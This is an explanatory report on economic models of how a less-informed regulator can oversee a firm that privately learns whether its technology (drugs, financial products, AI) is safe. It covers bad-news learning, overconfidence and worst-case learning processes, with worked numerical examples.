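# Regulating a risky technology when the firm learns about its safety

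## What do these models describe?

A firm that develops a new technology usually learns about its dangers before anyone else, and it has its own reasons to continue developing it. Economists have built a family of models of this situation, and their usual examples are drugs, financial products and artificial intelligence. They use the models to work out how far the firm will take the technology and what a regulator who knows less can do about it.

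Suppose a company has a new drug that may have a serious side effect. The company gives the drug to 100 patients, then to 1,000, and plans to go on to 10,000. After each step, it studies the results and decides whether to continue. The regulator receives a summary some months late. After the first 1,000 patients, nothing has gone wrong, and the company's scientists estimate an 80 percent chance that the drug is safe. The company wants to continue, but the regulator would stop here even if it had all the company's information.

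In these models, the company knows more than the regulator about the technology's safety, and the two would make different choices even with the same information. Together, these differences make regulation difficult. The regulator could leave every decision to the company if they wanted the same thing, or order it to stop at the right point if they had the same information.

### The parts of the model

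The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo reduced this situation to a short list of assumptions in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, since revised). This report uses "firm" and "regulator" where they use "agent" and "principal".

The technology is either safe or dangerous, and at the start nobody knows which. The firm and the regulator begin with the same belief, meaning the probability they give to the technology being safe. Their beliefs differ later only if the firm has seen something the regulator has not. The shared starting belief is a more convenient assumption than a realistic one. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey on the extreme risks of AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile answers differed by a factor of about 100, and the people who choose to build a technology may well be those who already thought it was safe.

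A single number, the level, measures how far the technology has been developed or used. It might be the number of patients who have taken a drug, the amount of research done, or the extent of deployment. A higher level is always better for society if the technology is safe and always worse if it is dangerous. At level zero, the technology has not been developed or used at all, and everyone's payoff is zero.

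The level can rise but not fall. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe several possible causes of this irreversibility. People who have learned to make a bomb or a synthetic pathogen cannot unlearn it. Users may depend on a product because everybody around them uses it. Once a developer has released the weights of an AI model (the numbers needed to run it), nobody can recall the copies. The assumption fits some cases better than others. A company can stop selling a drug, for example, so only the exposure that has already happened is irreversible.

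As the level rises, the firm learns. It sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more, though the model doesn't specify what the extra information is. The firm may run its own tests, or it may get the same results as the regulator but earlier. Its only signal may also be an accident, in which case it grows more confident that the technology is safe with each month that passes without one. The regulator may learn too, or may learn nothing for a while. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the second case as an approximation to the short run, when only the firm learns. How much more the firm knows depends a good deal on the technology. Randomized trials and reporting duties let a drug regulator see much of what the company sees. With AI, it is harder to predict even what anyone will learn from the next round of development.

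The regulator first announces a charge for each level at which the firm might stop. The charge can be negative, meaning a subsidy, or infinite, meaning a ban on going beyond that level. It may change as the regulator's own information changes. The regulator cares only about what the technology does, not about the money it collects, which it can return as a lump sum. The firm then decides whether to take part and, if so, when to stop.

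The charge cannot depend on the hidden truth about the technology's safety. If it could, the regulator would bill the firm for the full harm of a dangerous technology, and the firm's interests would match the regulator's. Koh and Sanguanmoo give familiar objections to this, such as the weakness of courts and the limits on what a firm can pay, and add one that is particular to new technologies. The regulator can base the charge on the truth only if the technology goes far enough to reveal it, but the regulator is trying to control how far a dangerous technology goes.

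### Expected payoff and risk aversion

Neither side knows which state it is in, so each weighs the two possible outcomes by its belief. Write μ for the belief and l for the level, and let v(safe, l) and v(dangerous, l) be society's payoffs in the two states. The regulator's expected payoff is then

V(μ, l) = μ · v(safe, l) + (1 − μ) · v(dangerous, l).

The firm makes the same calculation with payoffs of its own, u in place of v.

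Risk aversion is how much expected gain someone would give up to avoid uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose two people are each offered a coin toss that pays $50 or $150, with an average of $100. One would swap it for as little as a sure $90, and the other for as little as a sure $75. The first would give up $10 of expected gain and the second $25, so the second is more risk-averse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator is at least as risk-averse as the firm. Formally, the firm's utility is u = g(v), where v is the regulator's utility and g is increasing and convex, meaning that its curve never gets flatter as v rises. The firm therefore gives relatively more weight to large gains and less to large losses than the regulator does. Because g is convex, the average of g(v) over a gamble is at least as large as g of the average. So whenever the regulator prefers a gamble to a sure outcome,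 the firm does too, and the firm may also accept gambles that the regulator rejects.

### The level each side would choose today

If neither side will ever learn anything more, each picks the level with the highest expected payoff at its present belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this the static choice. Their assumption about risk implies that, at any given belief, the firm's static choice is at least as high as the regulator's.

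The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the drug company. The firm gains as much as society does if the drug is safe, but bears only half of the harm if it is dangerous. Both sides think there is an 80 percent chance that the drug is safe.

| Level | Society's payoff if safe | Society's payoff if dangerous | Regulator's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
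| 0 (no patients) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (100 patients) | 10 | −10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 (1,000 patients) | 18 | −30 | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| 3 (10,000 patients) | 24 | −60 | 7.2 | 13.2 |

The regulator does best at level 2 and the firm at level 3. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds 6 if the drug is safe, but society loses 30 if it is dangerous, so the regulator wants better than five-to-one odds of safety, or a believed probability above 83 percent. The firm gains the same 6 but loses only 15, so a probability above 71 percent is enough for it. They disagree about this step only when the probability is between 71 and 83 percent.

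The static choice is a benchmark, not a forecast of what the firm will do. A firm that expects to learn something from the next step may take it even if it looks slightly bad given the firm's current belief, because the firm can still stop afterwards if the results are poor. The regulator would have the same reason to continue if it had the firm's information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the order of the two choices still holds with any way of learning, in that the firm would stop no earlier than the regulator if both could see the same evidence.

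### Why the firm would go further

The papers give three reasons for the gap. The firm may be less averse to risk, as with the two people and the coin toss. It may not bear all the harm, for instance because a bankrupt company pays only what it owns. Or it may take an outsized share of the gains if the technology turns out well.

Only the first of these reasons is about attitude to risk in the ordinary sense. Koh and Sanguanmoo put all three under one assumption because each gives a convex g. A firm with a very cautious board still counts as less risk-averse than the regulator if somebody else will pay for most of the damage. The second and third reasons are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, if the drug company bore all of the harm but enjoyed twice society's benefit, each of its expected payoffs in the table would double, to 14, 22.8 and 26.4, but its choices would stay the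 same at every belief.

The models assume that a firm bears a smaller share of the harm from its technology than it captures of the benefit. Many firms capture only a small part of what their inventions are worth to other people. A firm that captured a tenth of the benefit and bore half of the harm would be too cautious from society's point of view, and the models do not cover it. The assumption seems reasonable for a technology whose worst outcome would cost far more than the firm could ever pay, but it is still a guess in each particular case.

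Koh and Sanguanmoo also model several firms racing each other. A disaster harms all the firms equally, and its size depends on how far the leading firm has gone. Each firm's gains are private and depend on how far it has gone itself. All the firms learn what any one of them learns. A firm that stops behind the leader gives up gains without preventing any harm, so no firm wants to stop first. In equilibrium they all stop at the same level, the one that the firm with the most to gain would choose alone. The regulator can therefore treat the industry as a single firm with that firm's gains. In this version each firm bears the full harm of a disaster, so the race takes the industry further than the regulator would choose only if the firm with the most to gain benefits more from a safe technology than society does.

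### Kinds of learning, and where the models come from

In the 2024 model, the firm learns by use, gaining evidence as more patients take the drug or more customers use the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) added learning by waiting, in which the firm gains evidence over time while the technology's level stays the same. Learning by use can bring a dangerous technology to a level that cannot be reversed, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a safe one. The two can also depend on each other, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for a long time.

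Learning is public when the regulator sees the same evidence as the firm, and private when the firm sees more. Most of the earlier models of technology regulation that Koh and Sanguanmoo discuss have public learning, including those of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles. In those models, everybody also knows in advance how the evidence will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo classify Acemoglu and Lensman's model as learning by waiting and the others as learning by use.

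These models draw on two older lines of research. One is about experimentation under uncertainty. Its standard example is a gambler with two slot machines, one with a known payout and one with an unknown payout, who can learn about the unknown one only by paying to play it. Economists used this problem to study when someone should give up on a risky option, and they usually assumed that news arrived in one particular way, to keep the mathematics manageable. The other line of research is about regulating firms that know more than their regulator. In the standard case, a monopoly knows its own costs, and the regulator has to choose rules that work tolerably well without that knowledge. Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of controlling a firm through prices and through quantities belongs to the same tradition.

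Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two lines of research by having a regulator oversee the gambler without seeing the results. The regulator also does not know how the firm learns, so it cannot infer from the firm's decision to continue what the firm has seen. The drug company that continues past 1,000 patients may be 75 percent or 95 percent sure, and the regulator cannot tell which.

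## How does learning make a firm more confident that its technology is safe?

The drug company in the earlier example grows more confident that its drug is safe when 1,000 patients have taken it and none has had the serious side effect. How much more confident it should be depends on how likely a dangerous drug would have been to hurt someone by then. If a dangerous drug would cause the side effect in one patient in 100, the absence of any cases among 1,000 patients means the drug is almost certainly not dangerous. But the company has learned very little if the rate would be only one in 100,000, because it would probably see no cases even if the drug were dangerous.

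Koh and Sanguanmoo call this type of learning a bad-news process. The firm receives either proof that the technology is dangerous or nothing, and as long as it receives nothing, its belief that the technology is safe never falls. They think this fits technologies whose harms are rare but large, such as a pandemic or a market crash.

### From silence to a number

In this example, 1,000 firms each develop a different technology. 900 of the technologies are safe and 100 are dangerous, but nobody can tell them apart, so each firm starts with a belief of 0.9 that its own is safe. A safe technology never produces bad news, while a dangerous one produces it at a rate of h = 0.5 per level.

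The rate of 0.5 applies, at each small step, only to the dangerous technologies that have not yet caused trouble, so their number shrinks exponentially. The fraction of dangerous technologies that have caused no trouble by level l is e^(−hl), which for h = 0.5 is 61 percent at level 1 (rather than half), 37 percent at level 2 and 5 percent at level 6.

By level 2, then, about 63 of the 100 dangerous technologies have produced bad news, and their developers know the truth. The other 937 firms have heard nothing. Of their technologies, 900 are safe and 37 are dangerous, so each of these firms should believe that its own is safe with probability 900/937, or about 0.961. With p for the starting belief, the general formula is

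belief after silence up to level l = p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−hl)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all technologies that are safe, and the bottom is the share that have shown no sign of danger so far, either because they are safe or because their danger has not yet appeared.

| Level | Dangerous technologies still silent, of 100 | Belief of a firm that has heard nothing | Share of all firms with bad news | Average belief of all firms |
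|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.900 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 0.961 | 6.3% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 0.985 | 8.6% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.994 | 9.5% | 0.9 |

The firm's belief that its technology is safe appears to level off near 1 partly because it is measured as a probability. In odds, the firm starts at 9 to 1 in favour of safety, and each further level of silence multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. They reach 24 to 1 at level 2 and 181 to 1 at level 6. Between levels 4 and 6, the belief rises by less than one percentage point, but the probability of danger falls by more than 60 percent. That fall matters to a firm whose next step could cause a very large loss.

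The rate can also change as the level rises. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's general version, if no bad news has arrived by a given level, the firm's belief that the technology is safe equals its starting belief divided by the probability of no bad news by that level. In the example, this probability is 0.937 at level 2, and 0.9 divided by 0.937 again gives 0.961.

### Why the average belief stays the same

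Developing a technology makes most firms more confident that it is safe and a few certain that it is dangerous, but the average belief does not change. At level 2, 93.7 percent of firms put the probability that their technology is safe at 0.961 and the other 6.3 percent put it at zero, so the average is still 0.9.

However a firm learns, if it revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the average of its possible future beliefs equals its current belief. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If the firm expected its belief to be higher next month, on average over everything that might happen, it would already have grounds for raising it today.

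A firm therefore grows more confident only as long as it has no accident. Most firms have none, and those that have one stop if they heed bad news. At level 6, 905 of the 1,000 firms are still operating and 95 have stopped after an accident. Each of the 905 is 99.4 percent sure that its technology is safe, and more confident than it was at the start.

All 905 firms have reasoned soundly, and their confidence is accurate because 900 of their technologies are safe. The other five firms have dangerous technologies, but they have the same evidence and the same belief as the rest, so they cannot tell from the record so far that they are among the five.

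### Good news, bad news and when to stop

When a firm receives no news, it becomes more confident that its technology is safe only if the news it might have received was bad. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied the opposite case, in which the news is good. Their players divide their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky option that is either good or worthless. Only a good option ever pays out, at random times, so a single success proves that the option is good. Keller and colleagues give the examples of health authorities trying out a drug that may be little better than a placebo, and of oil companies drilling at a new site.

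In this model, the players become more pessimistic about the risky option the longer they go without a success. With the same starting belief of 0.9 and the same rate of 0.5, now per unit of time, the belief falls to 0.77 after two units without a success and to 0.31 after six. If no success arrives, the belief eventually reaches a cutoff and the players abandon the risky option permanently. They stop somewhat later than they would if they cared only about immediate returns, because a success would also help them decide what to do afterwards.

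Suppose that a good option pays twice as much on average as the safe one, and that a single player discounts the future at a rate of 0.5. Under the formula that Keller and colleagues derive, the player abandons an option once they believe the probability that it is good has fallen to one third. This takes about 5.8 units of time if the option produces nothing. One good option in 18 produces nothing for that long, so the player abandons it by mistake.

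In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) model learning from failures instead of successes. The risky option is a new machine, and each breakdown costs its user a lump sum. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in passenger jets. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down. A user who is optimistic enough to start with the new machine keeps it until the first breakdown and then drops it forever. This version also has a cutoff belief, but it determines only whether the user starts. The longer the machine runs without a breakdown, the more confident the user becomes that it is good, so the user has no reason to stop unless it fails.

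With the numbers Keller and Rady use for their graphs, a user who looked only at immediate costs would start using the machine if at least 75 percent confident that it was good. A user who also counted the value of learning would start at 60 percent, and two users who cooperated and shared their results would start at 50 percent.

When only good news can arrive, people abandon some options worth keeping, whereas when only bad news can arrive, they keep using some dangerous ones until an accident happens. The second mistake is worse for a regulator who worries about disasters, and the learning process that Koh and Sanguanmoo identify as the worst for the regulator is a bad-news process. A single product can involve both kinds of learning. If a drug trial shows neither benefit nor harm, the company should become more doubtful that the drug works and more confident that it is safe.

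In both models the players also see each other's results, so four users of the same machine build up a clean record four times as fast as one. When only good news can arrive, each player is tempted to let the others do the experimenting. Keller and colleagues find that if all the players follow the same strategy, they give up at the same belief as a single player would, although they would do better as a group by continuing.

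When the news users watch for is a breakdown, each is still tempted to let others do the experimenting, but also has a reason to go first. A spell without breakdowns makes everybody more optimistic and leads the others to try the risky machine, and the first user then learns from their results too. Keller and Rady show that someone in a group will therefore try the machine when less confident that it is safe than a lone user would need to be.

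Keller and Rady's rule of continuing until the first breakdown depends on their assumptions that the user can return to the old machine at any time and that a breakdown causes the same average loss whenever it comes. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the level cannot fall and the possible harm grows with it, so the first bad news may come when most of the damage can no longer be undone.

Accidents are also rarely as conclusive as the simplest version assumes, since safe technologies sometimes fail too. Suppose a dangerous technology fails at a rate of 0.5 per level and a safe one at a rate of 0.1. If a firm's belief that its technology is safe is 0.9, one failure should lower that belief to 0.64. Four more levels without a failure would bring it back to 0.9, so even a perfectly rational firm can become more optimistic again after an accident. Keller and Rady also analyse this case and find that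 a user who was confident enough before a breakdown should keep using the technology after it.

### What a clean record cannot establish

The calculations so far took the rate of bad news as given, but often nobody knows it. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of which rates a clean record can rule out. If n independent trials have produced no failures, a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

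If each trial fails with probability q, n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. The rule comes from setting this probability equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

For the drug company's 1,000 patients, the bound is 0.3 percent. A drug that harmed a larger share of patients would have less than a 5 percent chance of harming none of the 1,000. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true share is below 0.3 percent; calculating that probability requires a starting belief. The company now wants to give the drug to 10,000 people. A side effect at the upper bound would harm about 30 of them, and the company's record gives no strong reason to rule that out. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 patients without a single case.

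In the example with levels, suppose a danger appears at a rate of 0.5 per level. At level 6, h times l is 3, so the chance of having seen no sign of the danger is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. Reaching level 6 without a sign is therefore strong evidence against such a danger. It is only weak evidence against a danger with a rate of 0.05 per level, because 74 percent of technologies with that danger would also have produced no sign by then.

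Each trial also has to be able to reveal the harm in question, and the trials have to be independent. Following 1,000 patients for one month provides no evidence about a side effect that takes a year to appear. If 1,000 customers hold the same financial product, a crash would hit all of them at once, so a year without a crash is closer to one trial than to 1,000.

Some dangers appear only when a technology reaches a high enough level. Suppose a dangerous technology causes no harm below level 8. Safe and dangerous technologies then have the same clean record below that level, so the firm's belief at level 7.9 should still be at its starting value of 0.9, however long the record is and however carefully the firm has kept it.

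A firm will seldom know which of these situations it is in. Suppose that, of the 100 dangerous technologies among the 1,000, half produce bad news at the rate of 0.5 and the other half do so only above level 8. At level 6, the technologies that have produced no bad news consist of 900 safe ones, 2.5 of the early type and all 50 of the late type. The firm's belief that its technology is safe should therefore be 0.945, rather than the 0.994 it would be if all 100 were of the early type, and further use below level 8 without bad news can never raise it above 0.947. About 95 percent of the remaining danger is of the late type, because a clean record below level 8 is evidence only against the early type.

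How serious this limit is depends on what the level measures. In an early version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that it could be, for example, the number of people who use a financial product, the research frontier in synthetic biology or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. The next thousand users of a financial product may be much like the last thousand. But a new biological technique or a larger AI model may be able to do things that no earlier one could, and then the earlier record may include no trial of the new danger.

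Koh and Sanguanmoo note that computer scientists disagree about how much tests can reveal about AI. They cite Cohen and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that safety tests on sufficiently capable systems that plan far ahead would probably be dangerous or uninformative.

### Overconfidence and different starting beliefs

The firm's confidence in the core model is justified because it starts from the same belief as the regulator, understands how its evidence is generated, and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Koh and Sanguanmoo relax these assumptions slightly in an extension where the firm may be wrong about what it will learn, but still correctly interprets the evidence it already has.

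An overconfident firm treats its record as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose that danger would become apparent at a rate of 0.05 per level, but the firm assumes 0.5. At level 6, the firm is 99.4 percent sure that its technology is safe, while its record justifies only 92.4 percent. It underestimates the probability of danger by a factor of about 14, solely because it assumed the wrong rate.

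A firm may also start with a different belief from the regulator's. Suppose the firm puts the probability that the technology is safe at 0.98 and the regulator puts it at 0.9, so their odds in favour of safety are 49 to 1 and 9 to 1. Both then watch the same six levels pass without bad news, which multiplies each one's odds by 20. The firm now puts the chance of danger at about one in 1,000 and the regulator at about one in 180. Both have become much more confident, but the firm's odds are still more than five times the regulator's, and shared evidence will not change that ratio if they agree on what the evidence means.

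These firms are hard to tell apart because all of them grow more confident with every level that passes without an accident, but they call for different responses. The regulator could resolve a disagreement with the rational firm by looking at the firm's data. With the overconfident firm, it would have to examine the firm's assumption about how soon a danger would appear, which a clean record cannot confirm. If anything, a long period without accidents shifts the remaining suspicion towards dangers that are slow to appear. If the firm and the regulator started from different beliefs, they would have to revisit the reasons they had for those beliefs before the first patient took the drug.

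## Why does growing confidence lead to more risk than the regulator would accept?

If a firm reasoned correctly and the regulator could see all its data, the two would hold the same belief about whether the technology is safe. They could still disagree about what to do next, and looking at the data again would not settle it. In the drug company's table, a belief of 75 percent was enough for the company to go from 1,000 to 10,000 patients, but not for the regulator.

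In this situation, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, the belief is high enough for the firm to continue but too low for the regulator to want it to. Under strong optimism, the belief is high enough for both. Which one applies depends on the level as well as the belief. A belief of 75 percent is weak optimism about the step to 10,000 patients, but strong optimism about the earlier step from 100 to 1,000, for which the regulator needs only 71 percent.

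In the model, the regulator never wants to continue when the firm wants to stop, because the firm is no more averse to risk than the regulator. So if the firm stops voluntarily, the regulator can conclude that it would have made the same choice. But if the firm continues, its optimism may be weak or strong.

### A firm that never wants to stop

The first example in the 2024 version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper is a firm whose gains and losses are proportional to the level. Suppose that each level brings the firm a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 9 if it is dangerous. At belief μ, the firm expects to gain

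μ · 1 − (1 − μ) · 9 = 10μ − 9

from each level, which is positive when μ is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. (The 2024 text has the gain on top of the fraction, which is a misprint.) At a belief of 0.91, the firm expects 0.10 from every further level, whether it is at level 5 or level 500, so it never stops.

The regulator counts the same gains and losses, plus a further harm of 0.05 times the level squared if the technology is dangerous. At a belief of 0.91, the regulator's expected payoff is 0.10 · l − 0.0045 · l².

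| Level | Firm's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff | Belief the regulator needs to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 5.0 | −6.3 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −35.0 | 0.950 |
| 200 | 20.0 | −160.0 | 0.967 |

The regulator wants to stop near level 11. The firm's belief is the same in every row, so its optimism turns weak there only because the regulator's requirement has risen above 0.91. A clean record might well raise the firm's belief to 0.94 by level 100, but the regulator would then require 0.95. The firm can therefore become more confident and still disagree more with the regulator, if the possible harm rises faster than the evidence of safety.

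The example is extreme because this firm is indifferent to risk and never has a reason of its own to slow down. In a second example, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can also grow without limit when both the firm and the regulator are risk-averse.

### The pull of future information

The firm in that example expected to learn nothing more, but the prospect of learning gives a firm another reason to take the next step. Koh and Sanguanmoo divide the benefit of going further into the value of a higher level given the firm's present belief and the value of what the firm will learn there. The value of learning is never negative, because the firm can ignore what it learns, and it can outweigh the value of the higher level when that is negative.

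Suppose the drug company has treated 100 patients and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the drug is safe. To the company, the three levels are worth 10, 18 and 24 if the drug is safe and −5, −15 and −30 if it is dangerous. Stopping at 100 patients has an expected value of 2.5, while going on to 1,000 and stopping there has an expected value of 1.5, so the company would stop at 100 if it had nothing more to learn.

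Now suppose the results from 1,000 patients would settle whether the drug is safe. The company could then go on to 10,000 patients if it is safe and stop at 1,000 if it isn't, for an expected payoff of 0.5 · 24 − 0.5 · 15 = 4.5. The information adds 3 to the value of the step, which more than covers the loss of 1. To take this step, the company now needs to be only 42 percent confident that the drug is safe, down from 56 percent.

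The regulator's requirement also falls, from 71 percent to 59 percent, because the regulator values the chance to learn. But at 50 percent it would still stop. It expects 0 from stopping at 100 patients and −3 if the company continues. The company's evidence will be perfect, but 1,000 patients must take the drug before anyone has it. When evidence also arrives with time, the prospect of learning can instead favour restraint because, as Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, holding a technology back preserves the option of halting it later.

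### The worst way for the firm to learn

A regulator seldom knows what kind of evidence a firm will receive. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore ask which learning process would be worst for a regulator whose own belief stayed fixed. One can picture an adversary who chooses what the firm learns and when, and who wants dangerous technologies to go as far as possible. The adversary cannot deceive the firm, which updates its belief correctly, or force it to continue.

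The adversary's best choice, by their theorem, is for the firm to learn nothing until it reaches the level at which it would have stopped without any learning. After that, bad news arrives just often enough that a firm that hasn't received any is barely willing to continue.

In the drug example, suppose 100 companies each put the probability that their drug is safe at 0.5, and 50 of the drugs are safe and 50 are dangerous. If the companies learned nothing, they would all stop at level 1, where society gains 10 from each safe drug and loses 10 from each dangerous one, so the regulator's expected payoff would be zero.

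A company continues to level 2 only if its belief that its drug is safe is at least 5/9. The adversary gives proof of danger to 10 of the companies with dangerous drugs. The other 90 include all 50 with safe drugs, so each now has a belief of 50/90, exactly the minimum, and continues. Level 3 requires a belief of 5/7. The adversary gives proof of danger to 20 more companies with dangerous drugs, which leaves 70 companies with a belief of 50/70, and all of them continue to level 3.

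| Level where the company stops | Companies with safe drugs | Companies with dangerous drugs | Society's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −600 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 1,200 − 1,200 = 0 |

The total is −700, or −7 per company. Every safe drug reaches the highest level, so all of the damage the adversary does comes from dangerous drugs whose developers grew more confident and carried on. Their beliefs follow the formula for silence from the previous section, p/(1 − G(l)), where p is the starting belief and G(l) is the probability that bad news has arrived by level l. The 2024 paper misprints this formula in its definition of a bad-news process, and the later version corrects it.

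The worst learning process for the regulator may involve very little bad news. Suppose the firm with proportional gains and losses also bears some of the accelerating harm, at 0.02 times the level squared, compared with 0.05 times for the regulator. With a belief of 0.91 that the technology is safe and nothing to learn, the firm would stop near level 28, and the regulator's expected payoff would be about −0.7. If the technology can go as far as level 100, the worst process gives bad news to only 2 firms in 100 before that level, so the industry's record would look nearly spotless to an outsider. The belief of the other 98 rises only from 0.91 to 0.929, yet the regulator's expected payoff falls to about −22.

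### Why no other process is worse

The proof in the 2024 version begins by ruling out any process under which a firm sometimes stops while still unsure, as the drug companies do at level 1 if they learn nothing. The adversary can always improve on such a process by splitting the unsure firms into two groups. One gets proof of danger and stops where it would have stopped anyway, while the other becomes just confident enough to continue.

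The split alone doesn't change the regulator's expected payoff, because at a fixed level that payoff is linear in the belief, and the average belief stays the same. The regulator loses afterwards, when the more confident firms go further than it would like. In the drug example, this lowers the regulator's expected payoff from 0 to −4 after the first split and to −7 after the second. Once the adversary has used up every such opportunity, firms stop below the maximum level only on proof of danger, which leaves a bad-news process.

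The adversary's problem is now to choose G, the timing of the bad news. A safe technology always reaches the maximum level L, and a dangerous one stops at the level s where its developer gets the news, or at L if no news comes before then. To keep the firm going at a level l, the adversary has to satisfy

p · [u(safe, L) − u(safe, l)] ≥ ∫ [u(dangerous, l) − u(dangerous, s)] dG(s),

where the integral runs over all s from l to L. On the left is what the firm can still gain if the technology is safe, and on the right is what it can still lose if the technology is dangerous, each weighted by its probability. With too little bad news, too many dangerous technologies remain and the firm stops. With more than it needs, the adversary stops dangerous technologies earlier than necessary, which helps the regulator.

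The last step is to show that the two sides of the constraint are equal at every level from the point where bad news begins. Koh and Sanguanmoo assign a weight to the constraint at each level and prove that, with those weights, no other timing would leave the regulator worse off. This step needs a condition on the regulator's and the firm's attitudes to risk, because the adversary can also keep a firm going by giving little bad news now but a lot at the next level, so that the firm continues to learn more at that level.

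With the 100 drug companies, for example, the adversary could give bad news to 1 company at level 1 and 35 at level 2. The companies that go on to level 2 would have a belief of 0.505, less than the 0.556 they would need if they expected no more news. But only 14 dangerous drugs would reach level 3, instead of 20. The regulator's expected payoff would again be −7, because society's loss from a dangerous drug is twice the company's at every level, and the adversary gains nothing by moving harm from one level to another.

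If a dangerous drug at level 3 caused society a loss of 90 instead of 60, and the company still lost 30, the regulator's payoff would be −13 under the original process and about −11 under the alternative. The adversary would then want as many dangerous drugs as possible to reach the top level, and would not use bad news at level 2 to make the earlier step attractive.

The condition is that, when the technology is dangerous, the ratio of the regulator's extra loss from one more level to the firm's rises with the level. Equivalently, the regulator's absolute risk aversion (how sharply a utility curve bends relative to its slope) is at least as high as the firm's in the dangerous case. In the proportional example, the ratio at level l is (9 + 0.1 · l)/9, which rises from 1 at level 0 to about 2.1 at level 100.

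In the 2025 version, the condition follows from the general assumption that u = g(v) with g convex. The ratio is then 1 divided by the slope of g, and as the level of a dangerous technology rises, v falls to where g is flatter. If the condition fails but each side's preferred level still changes smoothly with its belief, the worst case is still a bad-news process, though the firm may strictly prefer to continue at some levels.

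In this worst case, unlike in the ordinary case above, future information is worth nothing to the firm, which would do just as well by stopping as by continuing to the next piece of news. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a firm's caution about what future tests will reveal does not protect the regulator, because a firm that distrusts its own ability to learn, or never thinks beyond the next step, would behave in the same way. The adversary exploits only the fact that the firm and the regulator require different beliefs for the same step.

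### Can better information for the firm leave the regulator worse off?

A firm's learning can leave the regulator worse off. In the drug company example, the regulator expects a payoff of 0 if the companies learn nothing and −7 under the worst learning process. How much the firm learns also matters. In the earlier example with proportional gains and losses, suppose the firm has a starting belief of 0.85 and a maximum level of 100. Before it begins, it can run a test that never gives a false alarm but catches only some dangerous technologies.

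| Share of dangerous technologies the test catches | Belief after a clean test | What the firm does after a clean test | Regulator's expected payoff before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.850 | Does not start | 0 |
| 30% | 0.890 | Does not start | 0 |
| 44% | 0.910 | Goes to level 100 | −33 |
| 60% | 0.934 | Goes to level 100 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.966 | Goes to level 100 | 43 |
| 100% | 1.000 | Goes to level 100 | 85 |

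Tests do damage when they catch between about 37 and 60 percent of dangerous technologies, which is enough to persuade the firm but not the regulator. Tests that catch fewer change nothing, and everybody benefits from tests that catch more. The most damaging test catches 37 percent, bringing the firm's belief to exactly 0.9 and giving the regulator an expected payoff of −47. This is the theorem's worst case for this firm, and a single test is enough to reach it because the belief the firm requires doesn't rise with the level.

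The same information would do no harm if the regulator decided how far the technology should go. After a clean result from the 44 percent test, the regulator would let it go to level 11 and expect a small gain. The harm arises because the firm acts on the result instead, and it stops only where stopping is in its own interest.

Information hurts the regulator here because it leads a firm to go ahead when it would otherwise have stayed out. If the firm had started with confidence of 0.91, it would have gone to level 100 without any test, and the regulator's expected payoff would have been −35. Bad news could then only help the regulator. If a dangerous technology were revealed to be dangerous at a rate of 0.005 per level, the regulator's expected payoff would rise to about −5, and at a rate of 0.01, to about 16. A regulator should therefore first ask what the firm would do if it learned nothing.

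### Is the worst case realistic?

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a bad-news process reasonably describes technologies whose harms are rare but large. But that doesn't mean the news arrives at the rate in the theorem, since nothing in biology or finance adjusts the frequency of accidents to the belief a firm needs.

The exact rate may not matter much, though, because a range of tests in the last table left the regulator worse off. It matters more whether evidence of danger appears quickly enough to keep up with the possible harm. Suppose again that a dangerous technology produces bad news at a rate of 0.01 per level. For the firm that starts at 0.91, the absence of bad news then raises its belief faster than the regulator's requirement rises, so its optimism is strong at every level. At half that rate, its optimism is weak from about level 24 to about level 230. Rare harms produce bad news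 at a low rate, and if they also grow quickly with the level, weak optimism can last for a long time.

There is little evidence that real developers are in this position. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention AI scientists who warn about the dangers of powerful systems but continue to work on them. This behavior is consistent with weak optimism, as they suggest, but also with expecting a competitor to build the same system anyway. The theorem also assumes that the regulator learns nothing while the firm learns, which does not describe a drug trial well. For rare and large harms, the worst case seems plausible enough to plan for, but nobody has measured how often firms come close to it.

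## How much does a small difference in risk attitudes matter?

A firm and a regulator can agree on a technology's possible benefits and harms but differ in how much they dislike risk. In an example from the 2024 version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper, the regulator loses little by leaving decisions to the firm if this difference is small enough. But if the regulator is at least twice as risk-averse as the firm, its loss in the worst case has no limit.

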